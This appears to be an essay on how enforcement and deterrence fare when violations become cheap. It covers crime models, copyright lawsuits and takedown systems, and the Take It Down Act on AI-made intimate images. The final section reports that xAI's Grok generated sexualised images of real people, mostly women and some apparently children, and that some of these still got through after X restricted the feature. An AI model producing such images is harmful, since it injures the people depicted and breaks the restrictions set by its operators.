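Suppose two people can each gain $52 from a severe crime or $26 from a moderate one, and the penalty for either is $100. If both commit severe crimes, the enforcer investigates each of them half the time, so each expects a $50 penalty and comes out $2 ahead on average. If only one switches to moderate crime, that person's chance of investigation falls to, say, 40%. The expected penalty is then $40 against a gain of $26, an average loss of $14, so neither person switches.

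If the penalty for moderate crime is cut to $56, stepping down costs only $22.40 on average and leaves a profit of $3.60, which is better than $2. But once both people have stepped down, each again faces a 50% chance of investigation and expects to pay $28 for a gain of $26, so both do better by stopping altogether. The lighter penalty ends the wave even though nobody commits the moderate crime for long.

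If there is no wave of violations, the same discount can lead people to offend who would otherwise have complied, and Bond and Hagerty find that the maximum penalty for every offence is often better. A legislature setting one schedule of penalties for both situations therefore has to judge which it is likely to face. For AI-made images, a graded schedule might set a much lower penalty for making a single picture than for running a service that makes thousands.

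Bond and Hagerty also show that extra capacity to investigate can increase severe crime. Suppose the authorities can investigate one person in ten, and everyone commits a moderate crime that brings in $85 and carries a $60 penalty. Each person faces a 10% chance of investigation and nets $79 on average. A severe crime brings in $170 and carries a $100 penalty, but anyone who committed one would stand out and certainly be investigated. They would net only $70, so everyone sticks to moderate crime.

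If the agency expands until it has one investigation for every three people, moderate offenders face a 33% chance of investigation and net $65. Severe crime still nets $70, so it now pays better. This result depends on fairly accurate signals, and the same expansion makes it more likely that people less inclined to crime commit none. Bond and Hagerty conclude that an agency may do better to spend new money working out whom to investigate, because in their model, when there is no crime wave, better information reduces crime without encouraging severe crime. A platform that helped investigators tell a commercial operator from a one-time user would supply that kind of information.

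### When more violations don't lower p

These results all require p to fall as violations rise, which doesn't always happen. Bar-Gill and Harel (2001), in *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions*, found that the crime rate's effect on the expected sanction varies in both direction and size.

Private claims are one exception, because if every violation has its own victim who can sue, the number of potential enforcers grows with the harm. Suppose that 10% of victims in the worked example win $200, however many violations there are. A fall in act cost from $40 to $0 then doubles violations from 400 to 800, but there is still only one possible outcome and no tipping point. This works only if victims can find lawyers and the courts can hear more cases, since a fixed number of judges would bring the congestion back in the courts.

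A single case can also cover many acts. A prosecutor doesn't need 500 trials for one person who makes 500 images, so the number of violators, rather than the number of images, strains capacity. A lawsuit against the firm that made the tool could cover the acts of many users.

Some enforcement capacity can expand quickly. A camera can record every car that runs a red light at a junction, while a police officer there can stop only one driver at a time. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* describes a survey by Retting and Williams in which 61% of people in cities with cameras thought it likely that someone running a red light there would get a ticket, compared with 46% in cities without them. The gap is modest given that cameras can work continuously, and differences between the cities may explain part of it. Cameras also benefit from number plates,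 which identify the car. AI may reduce the work of detecting violations online as cameras do on roads, but somebody still has to identify the account's owner.

Enforcers can also learn from handling many cases. Garoupa and Jellal (2003) changed the standard model so that each detection and conviction makes the next one cheaper, because the agency accumulates data about offenders and their methods. The hundredth case against users of the same image tool should take less work than the first, which partly offsets the growth in the number of cases. Tabarrok accepts that governments also put more resources into enforcement as crime rises, but he thinks the public reacts slowly. Legislators who set budgets once a year have little time to respond to a tool that spreads in weeks.

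Competition among violators counteracts the effect of congestion by making each violation less profitable. In Conley and Wang's *Crime and ethics* (2006), a model of property crime, additional thieves dilute enforcement but also leave less for each thief to steal. Sellers of unlawful images would likewise earn less per sale if cheap tools drove the price down from $55 to $5. Competition would not discourage a person who makes an image out of spite, because that person is not trying to sell it.

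Finally, congestion matters only when enforcers are busy. If so few victims come forward that only 3% of violations could end in a sanction, about 940 of the 1,000 people would violate when the act is free. Enforcers would handle 28 cases a month with room for 100, so hiring more would not help. Online abuse before generative AI may have been closer to this case than to an overwhelmed court, since many police and prosecutors were indifferent to it. The remedy then is to remove earlier obstacles, such as the difficulty of identifying violators and the cost of bringing a claim, though enforcers might well run short of capacity afterward.

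### Field evidence on tipping

Tabarrok's favourite example is graffiti on the New York subway. When the city cleaned a few cars at a time, vandals soon painted them again. Cleaning nearly all the cars in a short time was more effective, and the results lasted longer. A tipping point would produce this result, but the example is an anecdote without a comparison group. Cleaning also removed the reward for vandals, who want people to see their work.

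The effects of other crackdowns have faded, including those of the drunk-driving campaign that Tyler describes and of many police operations against open-air drug markets. If those campaigns had pushed violations below a tipping point, the improvement should have lasted, but they may have been too small to reach it. Even a lasting improvement would not clearly show that a tipping point exists, since people can go on expecting inspections for a while after the inspectors have left.

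The most systematic evidence comes from *Structural Estimation of a Becker-Ehrlich Equilibrium Model of Crime* (Fu and Wolpin, 2018), the first study to fit data with a crime model that allows several possible outcomes. It uses 2008 data on property crime, arrests, police numbers, jobs and wages from 238 American metropolitan areas. In about 80% of the simulated cases, an area with the same people and the same police force could have settled at either of two crime rates, and fewer than 0.3% of cases had only one possible rate.

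Fu and Wolpin also estimated how much of the difference in crime between particular cities came from the outcome each had ended up in. They found that Atlanta's rate would have been 15% lower, at 5.2 crimes per 100 people instead of 6.1, if it had been in the outcome equivalent to Philadelphia's, which would have closed almost the whole gap between the two cities. Houston's rate would have fallen only from 6.5 to 6.4, so its higher crime mostly had other causes.

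These differences are much smaller than the one between zero and 724 in the worked example. They also depend on Fu and Wolpin's modeling assumption that a given police force makes fewer arrests per crime when crime is higher. The study estimates how large the effect of congestion would be if that assumption holds, but doesn't show any city moving from one outcome to the other. Property crime also differs from a lawsuit over an image, where the victim has to do much of the work that police do after a burglary.

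The study is more useful as a warning about how to measure the value of extra enforcement. Fu and Wolpin estimated that 20% more police in every area would cut property crime by about 8%. The estimate rose to about 12% when they re-estimated the model assuming that every area was always in its highest-crime outcome, and fell to about 2% when they assumed the lowest.

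## Copyright and takedown systems at platform scale

Online copying is a long-running test of what happens to the law when an unlawful act becomes almost free. Before the internet, someone who wanted to give an album to a thousand strangers had to make and mail a thousand copies. After the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, they only had to leave their computer on and let others download the album.

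Copyright owners have sued individual users, but each user had only a tiny chance (p) of facing the large sanction (f). They have also asked platforms to take copies down, which works far more often but usually penalizes the uploader very little.

### Suing the people who shared

In September 2003, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents US record companies, sued 261 people for sharing songs. By late 2007 the industry had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000, according to *RIAA v. The People*, a history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the campaign. Investigators used the same file-sharing software as everyone else, searched for the record companies' songs and noted the internet address of each computer offering them. An address identifies only a connection, so the RIAA needed the internet provider to supply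 a name. At first it demanded names without filing a lawsuit. After an appeals court ruled against this in December 2003, it had to sue unnamed defendants and ask a judge to authorise the demand.

US copyright law lets copyright owners claim statutory damages, a sum per violation, without proving their actual loss. The minimum is normally $750 per song, so someone sharing 1,000 songs could owe $750,000. Most people accused of sharing songs settled for $3,000 to $11,000. Jammie Thomas, the first to go to trial, lost and was ordered to pay $222,000 for 24 songs. The judge later threw out the verdict over a mistake in the jury instructions and asked Congress to lower the penalties for individuals who share without a commercial motive.

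The expected sanction was still very small. About six months into the campaign, more than 20 million Americans were using file-sharing software. If 30,000 of 20 million people faced a claim over the four years to 2007, each person's chance of facing one was about 0.15%. A $5,000 settlement then had an expected cost of $7.50, less than the price of eight songs at 99 cents each.

People seem to have reacted strongly at first to the recording industry's lawsuits against file sharers. In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, or from about 35 million people to 18 million, according to *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads* (Mark, 2004). A fifth of those who still shared files said they did so less often because of the suits, according to *The Impact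 of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2004). Some of the drop may have come from respondents lying about something that could get them sued. The research firm NPD found that file sharing rose by 14% between September and November 2003.

*Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) used software to track 2,056 users of Kazaa, then a leading file-sharing network, so it did not rely on users to report their sharing honestly. The users shared less after the legal threats, and heavy sharers reacted differently from light ones. But plenty of music remained available, because everyone on a network can copy a song if even one person offers it.

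*Lesson Spurned*, a study of internet users' reactions to the campaign, found that the deterrent effect also faded slowly after 2003 and had only ever applied to music. People knew the record companies were the ones suing, so they kept swapping films and software. According to the monitoring firm Big Champagne, traffic on file-sharing networks doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. Internet connections were improving in those years, so sharing might have grown even faster without the lawsuits.

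Some file sharing also moved elsewhere instead of stopping, an effect called displacement. Users left Kazaa for eDonkey and BitTorrent, and some moved to encrypted networks or swapped files privately with friends. Others kept downloading but stopped offering files, because the RIAA sued only people who uploaded. These users paid close attention to liability and used what they learned to avoid it.

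Bringing claims in bulk led to mistakes. The RIAA accused a grandmother of using Kazaa on a type of computer that couldn't run it, and sued a woman who had died months earlier. Ray Beckerman, a lawyer who defended file sharers, told IP-Watch for *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) that defendants usually settled, innocent or not, often for over $5,000, because hiring a lawyer would have cost more. Settlements from innocent people weaken deterrence, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

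Sweden provides a cleaner measurement. On 1 April 2009, a law known as IPRED, after the European directive it implemented, began requiring internet providers to help copyright owners identify suspected file sharers. Nordstrom (2009), in *Sweden*, reported that Swedish internet traffic fell by more than 40% in the first days, before any court could have ruled on a case.

Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform. They estimate that the law cut internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the first six months. The traffic figure covers all internet use, so if file sharing made up half of traffic, sharing fell by about a third. An earlier version of the study, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

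The effects had almost disappeared after six months. Adermon and Liang think this was probably because enforcement was weak. Swedes seem to have overestimated the risk and then corrected themselves, much as drivers did after the drunk-driving crackdown. The drop in sharing, about a third, may have been far too small to bring it below a tipping point.

### Notice and takedown, step by step

US copyright owners already had a faster remedy than suing users. Notice and takedown is a system in which a platform must remove unlawful material after someone tells it about the material. Congress created one for copyright in 1998, in section 512 of the copyright statute. The section contains a safe harbour, a rule that shields a platform from liability as long as it meets set conditions. For a site that hosts users' uploads, the process runs as follows:

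1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful.
2. The platform promptly removes the copy and tells the uploader.
3. An uploader who thinks this was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which has to include a name and address and accept the authority of a US court.
4. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the owner and later restores the copy unless the owner goes to court. YouTube gives owners 10 business days to show that they have done so.
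5. The platform closes the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

A platform can lose the safe harbour if it ignores valid notices, has no working policy on repeat infringers, or knowingly leaves a specific unlawful copy online. The statute doesn't require it to search for copies. Even if the platform loses the safe harbour, the copyright owner still has to prove that it is responsible for its users' copying, which was the issue in the Supreme Court case *Cox v. Sony*. The Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images, borrows the notice and removal steps from copyright law.

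Takedown systems can handle enormous numbers of cases because they skip most of the steps between a violation and a sanction. Someone still has to find the copy and send a notice, but no one has to identify the uploader, persuade a judge or collect any money.

The uploader therefore has little to fear. Suppose a pirated film earns its uploader $20 in advertising before the platform removes it. Even if removal is certain, the uploader keeps the $20, since section 512 doesn't require anyone to pay it back. Removal cuts the gain (b) short but adds no fine, so it can make the upload pointless only if it happens before the copy earns anything.

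Closing an account penalizes someone whose channel took years to build far more than someone who opens a new account for every few uploads and can replace it in a few minutes.

The platform has much more to lose. If it lost its protection for 100,000 works and a court held it liable for the copying, the minimum statutory damages would normally be $75 million. It is also easy to find and able to pay. The law puts this pressure on a company that can prevent violations by others, which is called gatekeeper liability.

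### Billions of links

*A DMCA “Bot War”*, an article from the copyright news site TorrentFreak, reports that Google Search received over five billion removal requests in 2025, or about 14 million a day. Fifteen years earlier, the annual total was 250,000. The all-time total has since reached nearly 18 billion, according to TorrentFreak's *Google's Top DMCA Sender Plateaus at 70 Million Takedowns Per Week*. Microsoft's Bing handled requests for 254.7 million links in the first half of 2026 and accepted 99.7% of them.

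Of the links in the 2025 requests to Google:

- Google removed about 54%.
- About 35% weren't in its search index, so Google put them on a list to keep them out in future.
- Another 8% repeated earlier requests.
- Google took no action on about 3%, a group that included links to Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and government websites.

Software does most of this work on both sides. One company, Link-Busters, which acts for large book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of the links. Reporting was already concentrated in 2017. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (Ibosiola, Castro and colleagues, 2019) covers complaints from that year about 1.05 billion links, mostly sent to Google and Bing. The busiest tenth of senders reported over a billion of those links, and the rest reported about 550,000 in total. Takedown's enforcement capacity (K) is very high for a publisher that can hire Link-Busters and much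 lower for an individual who has to find each copy by hand.

The five billion requests are not a count of separate violations, because the bots report every page again when a pirate site moves the same library of books to a new address. They also sometimes predict addresses and report them before Google has found them. When a search engine grants a request, it removes only its link, and the copy stays on somebody else's server.

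Some reported copies do disappear. In 2018, Ibosiola and colleagues checked a sample of two million reported links and found that 22% of the domain names soon went offline, and a further 19% of the pages stopped working within a week of a complaint. The share of complaints followed by removal varied from 55% for the most successful sender to below 1% for others. In *Movie Pirates of the Caribbean*, Ibosiola, Steer and colleagues (2018) found that removals were more common on sites that specialised in streaming pirated films, where 84% of notices were followed by a removal. During the nine months of that study, one of the three link directories they followed shut down, and new streaming sites kept appearing in the others.

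### Content ID and the uploader's gain

YouTube went further than section 512 required. In 2007 the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion, and record labels threatened to sue too. YouTube responded by building Content ID, a system that compares every upload with a database of recordings and films supplied by rights holders. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) describes how a federal court later rejected Viacom's argument that the volume of infringing clips disqualified YouTube from the safe harbour. By then the prospect of liability had already changed YouTube's behaviour, and Content ID had been running for years.

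When Content ID finds a match, it automatically applies the response the rights holder has chosen, which can be to block the video, leave it online and track its audience, or take the advertising revenue. In 2025 the system made 2.5 billion claims, 14% more than the year before, and rights holders took the revenue in over 90% of cases, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. By the end of 2024 they had earned more than $12 billion this way.

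Taking the revenue should deter commercial uploaders better than removal alone. If a copy would earn $55 from advertising and the filter catches 90% of copies, the uploader can expect only $5.50. No court needs to impose a fine, because the platform controls the money. YouTube also checks for matches during the upload and tells the uploader about a likely claim, so some people will edit their video before anyone sees it. This is close to the sentinel role Nagin describes for police.

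When a copyright holder claims the advertising revenue from a video, the video stays online and keeps its audience, so the claim does little to discourage someone who posts a clip for attention or to send viewers to a website that sells something.

Content ID claims almost never lead to court. In 2025, 10,698 reached the stage where the rights holder had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit. That is at most one lawsuit for every 23 million claims, although rights holders can also sue without going through these steps.

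The filter also misses infringing uploads. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised uploads from July 2024 to May 2025 with more than 250 million views in total. They included a Disney film that had just reached cinemas and that over 200,000 people had already watched on YouTube.

### Wrong and abusive claims

Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of Content ID claims in 2025, but they won 67% of those disputes, which makes about 8.7 million successful disputes. That total doesn't measure how many claims were wrong, because some rights holders lose by default when they don't answer a dispute within 30 days, and many uploaders with a good case never dispute.

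A direct test suggests that mistakes are common. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) uploaded recordings and compositions to YouTube and compared its response with each work's copyright status. Their preliminary draft, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, reports that Content ID flagged about 90% of works from major record labels but only about 50% of works from others. Content ID also flagged nearly half of the lawful uploads in the test, though the share of all its claims that are wrong could be different.

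The software was mostly good at recognising music. The errors came largely from the ownership records, which rights holders supply themselves. For example, YouTube doesn't ask when a copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the work has entered the public domain. Filters also can't meaningfully judge whether a legal exception covers a parody or a review. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) gives this as a reason to think that wrongful claims are more common than reported.

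Deliberate abuse is concentrated where anyone can make a claim. YouTube limits Content ID to approved rights holders, of whom 4,454 used it in 2025, but its removal form is open to the public. In the second half of 2023, YouTube judged over 6% of removal requests through that form to be likely false claims of ownership. It rejected about the same number of other requests as invalid, often because the sender had left out necessary information. The abusers included businesses trying to remove a competitor's videos and people trying to suppress criticism.

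A false entry in Content ID can do more damage than a false takedown notice. One news channel uploaded public-domain footage of a NASA Mars rover to the database, and the system then made claims against other users of the footage, including NASA. In 2021, US prosecutors charged two men with taking millions of dollars in advertising revenue by posing as rights holders, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

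An uploader can dispute a false notice, but the counter-notice gives their name and address to the accuser. YouTube forwarded fewer than a quarter of the counter-notices for removals in the second half of 2023, mostly because the rest were incomplete or didn't explain the uploader's right to the material. Section 512 also lets people sue anyone who knowingly sends a false notice. An uploader who sues has to identify the sender, pay a lawyer and collect the damages, which are the same obstacles that copyright owners avoid by using takedown. Because notices are almost free to send, the system has its own problem deterring false ones.

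### How long unlawful posts stay up

Removal speed matters because the uploader and the audience get most of a copy's value before it disappears. A public European Union database records when platforms remove posts and why. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the time between posting and removal for about 512,000 records from 2024 in which five platforms gave illegality as the reason.

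In the model, τ is a platform's average delay in removing an illegal post, and the chance that the post is still online after t days is e^(−t/τ). The last column of the table gives this chance for one week.

| Platform | Records | Average delay (τ) | Still online after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 31% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 80% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 92% |
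| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 95% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 98% |

These figures are optimistic, because the formula gives too little weight to posts that stay up for a very long time, and the database leaves out anything the platforms never found. Most of the YouTube records concern copyright, with an average delay of 276 days.

Truong and colleagues then simulated how illegal posts spread among about 10,000 accounts, using a network of followers from Twitter. They compared removing illegal posts at different speeds with removing nothing. An average delay of under nine hours cut illegal material, and people's exposure to it, by about 95% or more. With a delay of one day, the number of people who saw any illegal material fell by only about 60%. Removal had a negligible effect when the delay exceeded a couple of weeks, and they describe it as futile after 46 days.

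By that standard, only TikTok was removing posts fast enough to matter much. But the result may understate the value of YouTube's removals. The simulation models a feed in which people share recent posts and old ones drop out of sight. On YouTube, people can find a film through search for years, so removing it after nine months still prevents later views.

Platforms report a median response to notices of under 24 hours, so much of the delay in removing a post probably comes before anyone has noticed it. A deadline that starts with the notice can't shorten that period. Deadlines may also lead platforms to remove lawful posts, because a firm that can be fined for being late has a reason to delete posts before checking them. France's Constitutional Council struck down a 24-hour removal rule for a similar reason.

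### Piracy that expects removal

Piracy channels on Telegram, a messaging service with over a billion monthly users, show how an unlawful business can plan for takedown. In *Binge, Bot, Repeat*, Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied 1,057 channels that shared pirated films and television. The channels offered 19,033 titles, and their posts had 4.85 billion views.

Operators spread the work over many channels, so losing one does limited damage. One channel may advertise a film and send viewers to another that holds the file, sometimes through several more in between. Bots deliver files on request, and some delete their messages minutes later to leave little evidence. The researchers found posts promoting a backup channel in 232 channels, often in case the main one disappeared. About 94% of the channels in the network they mapped belonged to a connected group.

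The study estimates that rights holders lost $17.49 billion, assuming that 1% of views led someone to watch the film or programme. That is about $360 per assumed viewer, which is hard to reconcile with the price of a rental or a month's subscription, even allowing for posts that offered many titles.

In a more informative experiment early in 2026, the researchers built software to find new piracy channels, and reported 1,101 of them to Telegram and, in many cases, to the film companies affected. Within two weeks, 524 (47.6%) had become inaccessible, and Telegram confirmed that it had acted against 309. The experiment had no comparison group of unreported channels, so some of the others may have closed anyway. It also followed channels rather than their operators, so it can't show how many operators opened new ones.

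Finding violations cheaply also moved the bottleneck to handling the reports. Of the 14 film companies that responded, five asked for one batch of reports a day because separate notices could overwhelm their staff.

Earlier enforcement helped create the piracy market on Telegram. Pirates used to depend on websites and file-hosting companies that authorities could seize, as they did with Megaupload. Pressure on those sites drove some pirates to Telegram, where they can store files on the platform itself and quickly replace a lost channel.

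### Deterring platforms and deterring uploaders

Rising takedown numbers don't prove that the law has failed to deter, since more uploads, more mirror sites and better bots would all raise them. A test of deterrence would compare how much people post with and without the threat of removal. Sweden's reform comes closest to this, but it threatened people with identification rather than removal. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that users may post less under stricter or faster moderation, but their simulation can't test this because it assumes that people post just as much however quickly the platform removes content.

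Theory suggests that takedown deters less as the act cost (c) of a violation falls. An uploader who loses a copy has to make and post another, so the sanction is roughly the act cost of doing so, plus whatever the account was worth. That sanction mattered when a replacement took an evening's work. If software can produce and post one in seconds, the sanction shrinks with the act cost, and even removing every copy won't make up for the difference. The uploader's gain is then reduced only if copies are removed before they find an audience or if the revenue is taken away.

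The evidence of deterrence is much stronger for platforms. YouTube built an expensive filter under the threat of lawsuits. Under European law, a platform like YouTube now avoids copyright liability only if it makes its best efforts to license material, uses up-to-date filters and prevents removed copies from returning. The threat of liability works on companies with assets and a business to protect, but pirates can move to services that are harder to reach or slower to act, as Telegram appears to be.

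Content ID also needs an original to compare uploads against. A record company can register a song once, and the system will check every later upload for it. A newly generated image of a private person has no reference file, so somebody usually has to find the first copy before a filter can look for more.

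## AI-made intimate images and the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act is the most direct test so far of whether new liability can deter an act that AI has made easy. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Nearly every US state already had some law against sharing intimate images without consent, though Ohio, for example, had none aimed specifically at AI fakes. The Act was the first federal law to make publishing such images a crime.

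Under the Take It Down Act, people who publish these images can go to prison, and since 19 May 2026, platforms that fail to remove them can face civil penalties. The evidence on whether the threat of prison deters publishers is discouraging, and the penalties for platforms are too new for the main studies to have measured their effect.

### Prison for publishers, penalties for platforms

The Act's criminal provisions prohibit knowingly publishing, or threatening to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. They apply to real photographs and to AI-made images, which the Act calls digital forgeries. Publishing a forgery carries up to two years in prison per violation, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Federal Charges Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act Address AI-Generated Explicit Imagery*. Making an image and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act.

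The Act requires most websites and apps that host users' posts to give people a way to report an intimate image and to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Orrick, lists what a valid request must include: a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these requirements, and the penalty is $53,088 per violation.

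This is a stronger threat than the one under section 512 of copyright law, because ignoring a valid request is itself the violation and the victim doesn't have to go to court.

The platform also has to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, which helps a victim whose picture spreads from account to account. This doesn't help much against someone who can generate new pictures of the same person in seconds, because the victim has to find and report each one separately.

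### Three forums after the House vote

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn for good. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines what happened next on three other sites. It treats the House vote and the shutdown as a single shock because they came too close together for their effects to be separated.

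The data run from November 2024 to September 2025. Website A, which the researchers don't name to avoid sending it visitors, is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for deepfakes. Website B, also unnamed, is an image-sharing site where users tag their posts. The third site is 4chan, an anonymous forum with a board for sexual requests. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts from that board and found that 86% asked for a sexual fake of a real person. The posts often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

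In a simple comparison of activity before and after the vote, a general rise in traffic could look like an effect of the law, so the researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they found the weighted mix of other pornography sections on the same site whose activity had most closely matched its own before the vote. They used that mix to estimate how active the deepfake section would have been afterwards without the vote.

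To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the procedure on the other sections, where the law should have had no effect. If the law had a real effect, the deepfake section should stand out. The table shows the average weekly gap in the 23 weeks after the vote and each section's rank.

| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Weekly gap from the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
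| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

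Activity rose clearly on all three sites, and the only fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The increases were also large. Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole period, so an extra 737 is about half the weekly average.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users mostly moved instead of stopping. A similar move happened in 2018, when MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. They also cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith on two US laws against sex trafficking, passed that same year. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed, and within months sites outside US jurisdiction had more advertisements and more visitors.

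But displacement can't account for most of the increase unless many people who had only watched on MrDeepfakes began posting elsewhere. In about seven years, MrDeepfakes had accumulated 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors, or about 130 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that.

One possible explanation is that image generators were improving during these months. Ordinary pornography sections would not reflect that improvement, so deepfake posts might have exceeded the estimate even without the Act. The Act could even have slowed a steeper rise. The study is therefore better evidence against a large fall in activity than for an increase caused by the Act.

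The timing also leaves the cause of the increase on Website A unclear. Posts there began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around the deadline for websites to submit a risk assessment under Britain's Online Safety Act. The increase held up when the researchers moved the start of the test back to 16 March, with a gap of 763 posts a week. 4chan was also offline for 11 days in April and came back three days before the vote. On Website B, the "AI-generated" tag doesn't require a real person in the picture, and the tags for fakes and celebrities showed no clear change. The researchers warn that users there may have changed how they label posts.

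Most importantly, the data end more than seven months before the platform duty began and before anyone had been convicted under the criminal part, so they show how people reacted to the announcement of a threat. Sweden's file-sharing law had an effect within days, but it made violators easier to identify. The Take It Down Act raised the penalty without making anonymous posters easier to find. Given the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity, one would expect a weak reaction.

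*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. Many people in these communities were evidently familiar with the law and unconcerned about it.

The same study describes a supply chain that the Act largely doesn't cover. On 4chan, users shared 156 small add-on files, each of which adapts an image generator to depict one of 141 female celebrities. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures of the target. People who wrote guides and answered beginners' questions were linked to 56% of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator. Posting a guide or an add-on file is not publishing an intimate image, so the Act's criminal offence doesn't apply.

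Companies reacted more than users did, as they had with copyright. Civitai, a major repository of image models, tightened its policies in the spring of 2025 because it expected more scrutiny. Medeiros and colleagues report that Civitai's policy on real people's likenesses had a measurable effect.

### The first prosecutions

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. In September a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). He had posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

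Strahler's 15 years were also for cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary violator can expect. Someone who makes one fake of a classmate is unlikely to think his case resembles Strahler's. Being caught also didn't stop Strahler at first. Local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 and released him, and he went on harassing his victims. They charged him again in April, he posted bond, and more women came forward in June.

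On 19 May 2026, federal agents arrested two more men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez, in separate cases. Prosecutors accuse them of posting thousands of sexual deepfakes of actresses, singers, politicians and acquaintances, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Hernandez allegedly posted 113 albums, which depicted about 50 women and drew nearly a million views.

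Investigators appear to have found the two men with account records, internet addresses and public information, as Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026) describes. These methods are routine, so investigators' time may be a bigger obstacle than anonymity to catching prolific posters who keep an account.

Prosecuting prolific posters does little to deter everyone else. 4chan's request board had about 42,000 threads in the study period. If 86% of them asked for a fake, as in the sample, the board received about 36,000 requests in under a year. Suppose every request led to one publication, prosecutors brought 100 cases a year over this board alone, and every case ended in the maximum sentence of two years. The chance of a sanction for each publication would be below 0.3%, and the expected sanction would be about two days in prison. So far, only a handful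 of cases have been reported for the entire internet.

Two days in prison might still put off many people, if they believed in it. Judging by the forum comments, they don't.

Prosecutors could already punish some of this conduct under older laws. In one recent case described by the Justice Department, a Michigan man who had used AI-made pornography to harass someone pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, which carries up to five years in prison, compared with up to two for publishing a forgery under the Act. The new offence therefore adds most when someone publishes a forgery without otherwise stalking or threatening the victim, which may well be the more common case.

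US authorities have also used the Act against whole websites. They seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fakes of famous women, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. One seizure can cut off access to more images than any victim could report. Whether it reduces the total number of fakes depends on how many users move to other sites, and what happened after MrDeepfakes shut down is not encouraging.

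### Grok before and after the restrictions

The largest known burst of such images came between the Act's two start dates. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok, which reduced the four steps of making and spreading a fake to one public request. In the following weeks, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated millions of sexualised images of real people, including children. Musk had joined in by asking Grok to put his own face on a picture of a man in a bikini. He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal material would face consequences.

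X announced its restrictions on 9 and 14 January 2026. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data on 19 February, so their results describe what got past the restrictions. They used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times until 27 March and gathered about 2 million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041.

An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made it. A researcher read them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the whole set. Excluding cases where the user seemed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits and peaked slightly above 6%, so one bad week can't explain the overall figure.

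Most requests singled out one person, and 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. About 23% were private individuals, but that figure is rough, because the model that sorted people into public roles was right only 52% of the time.

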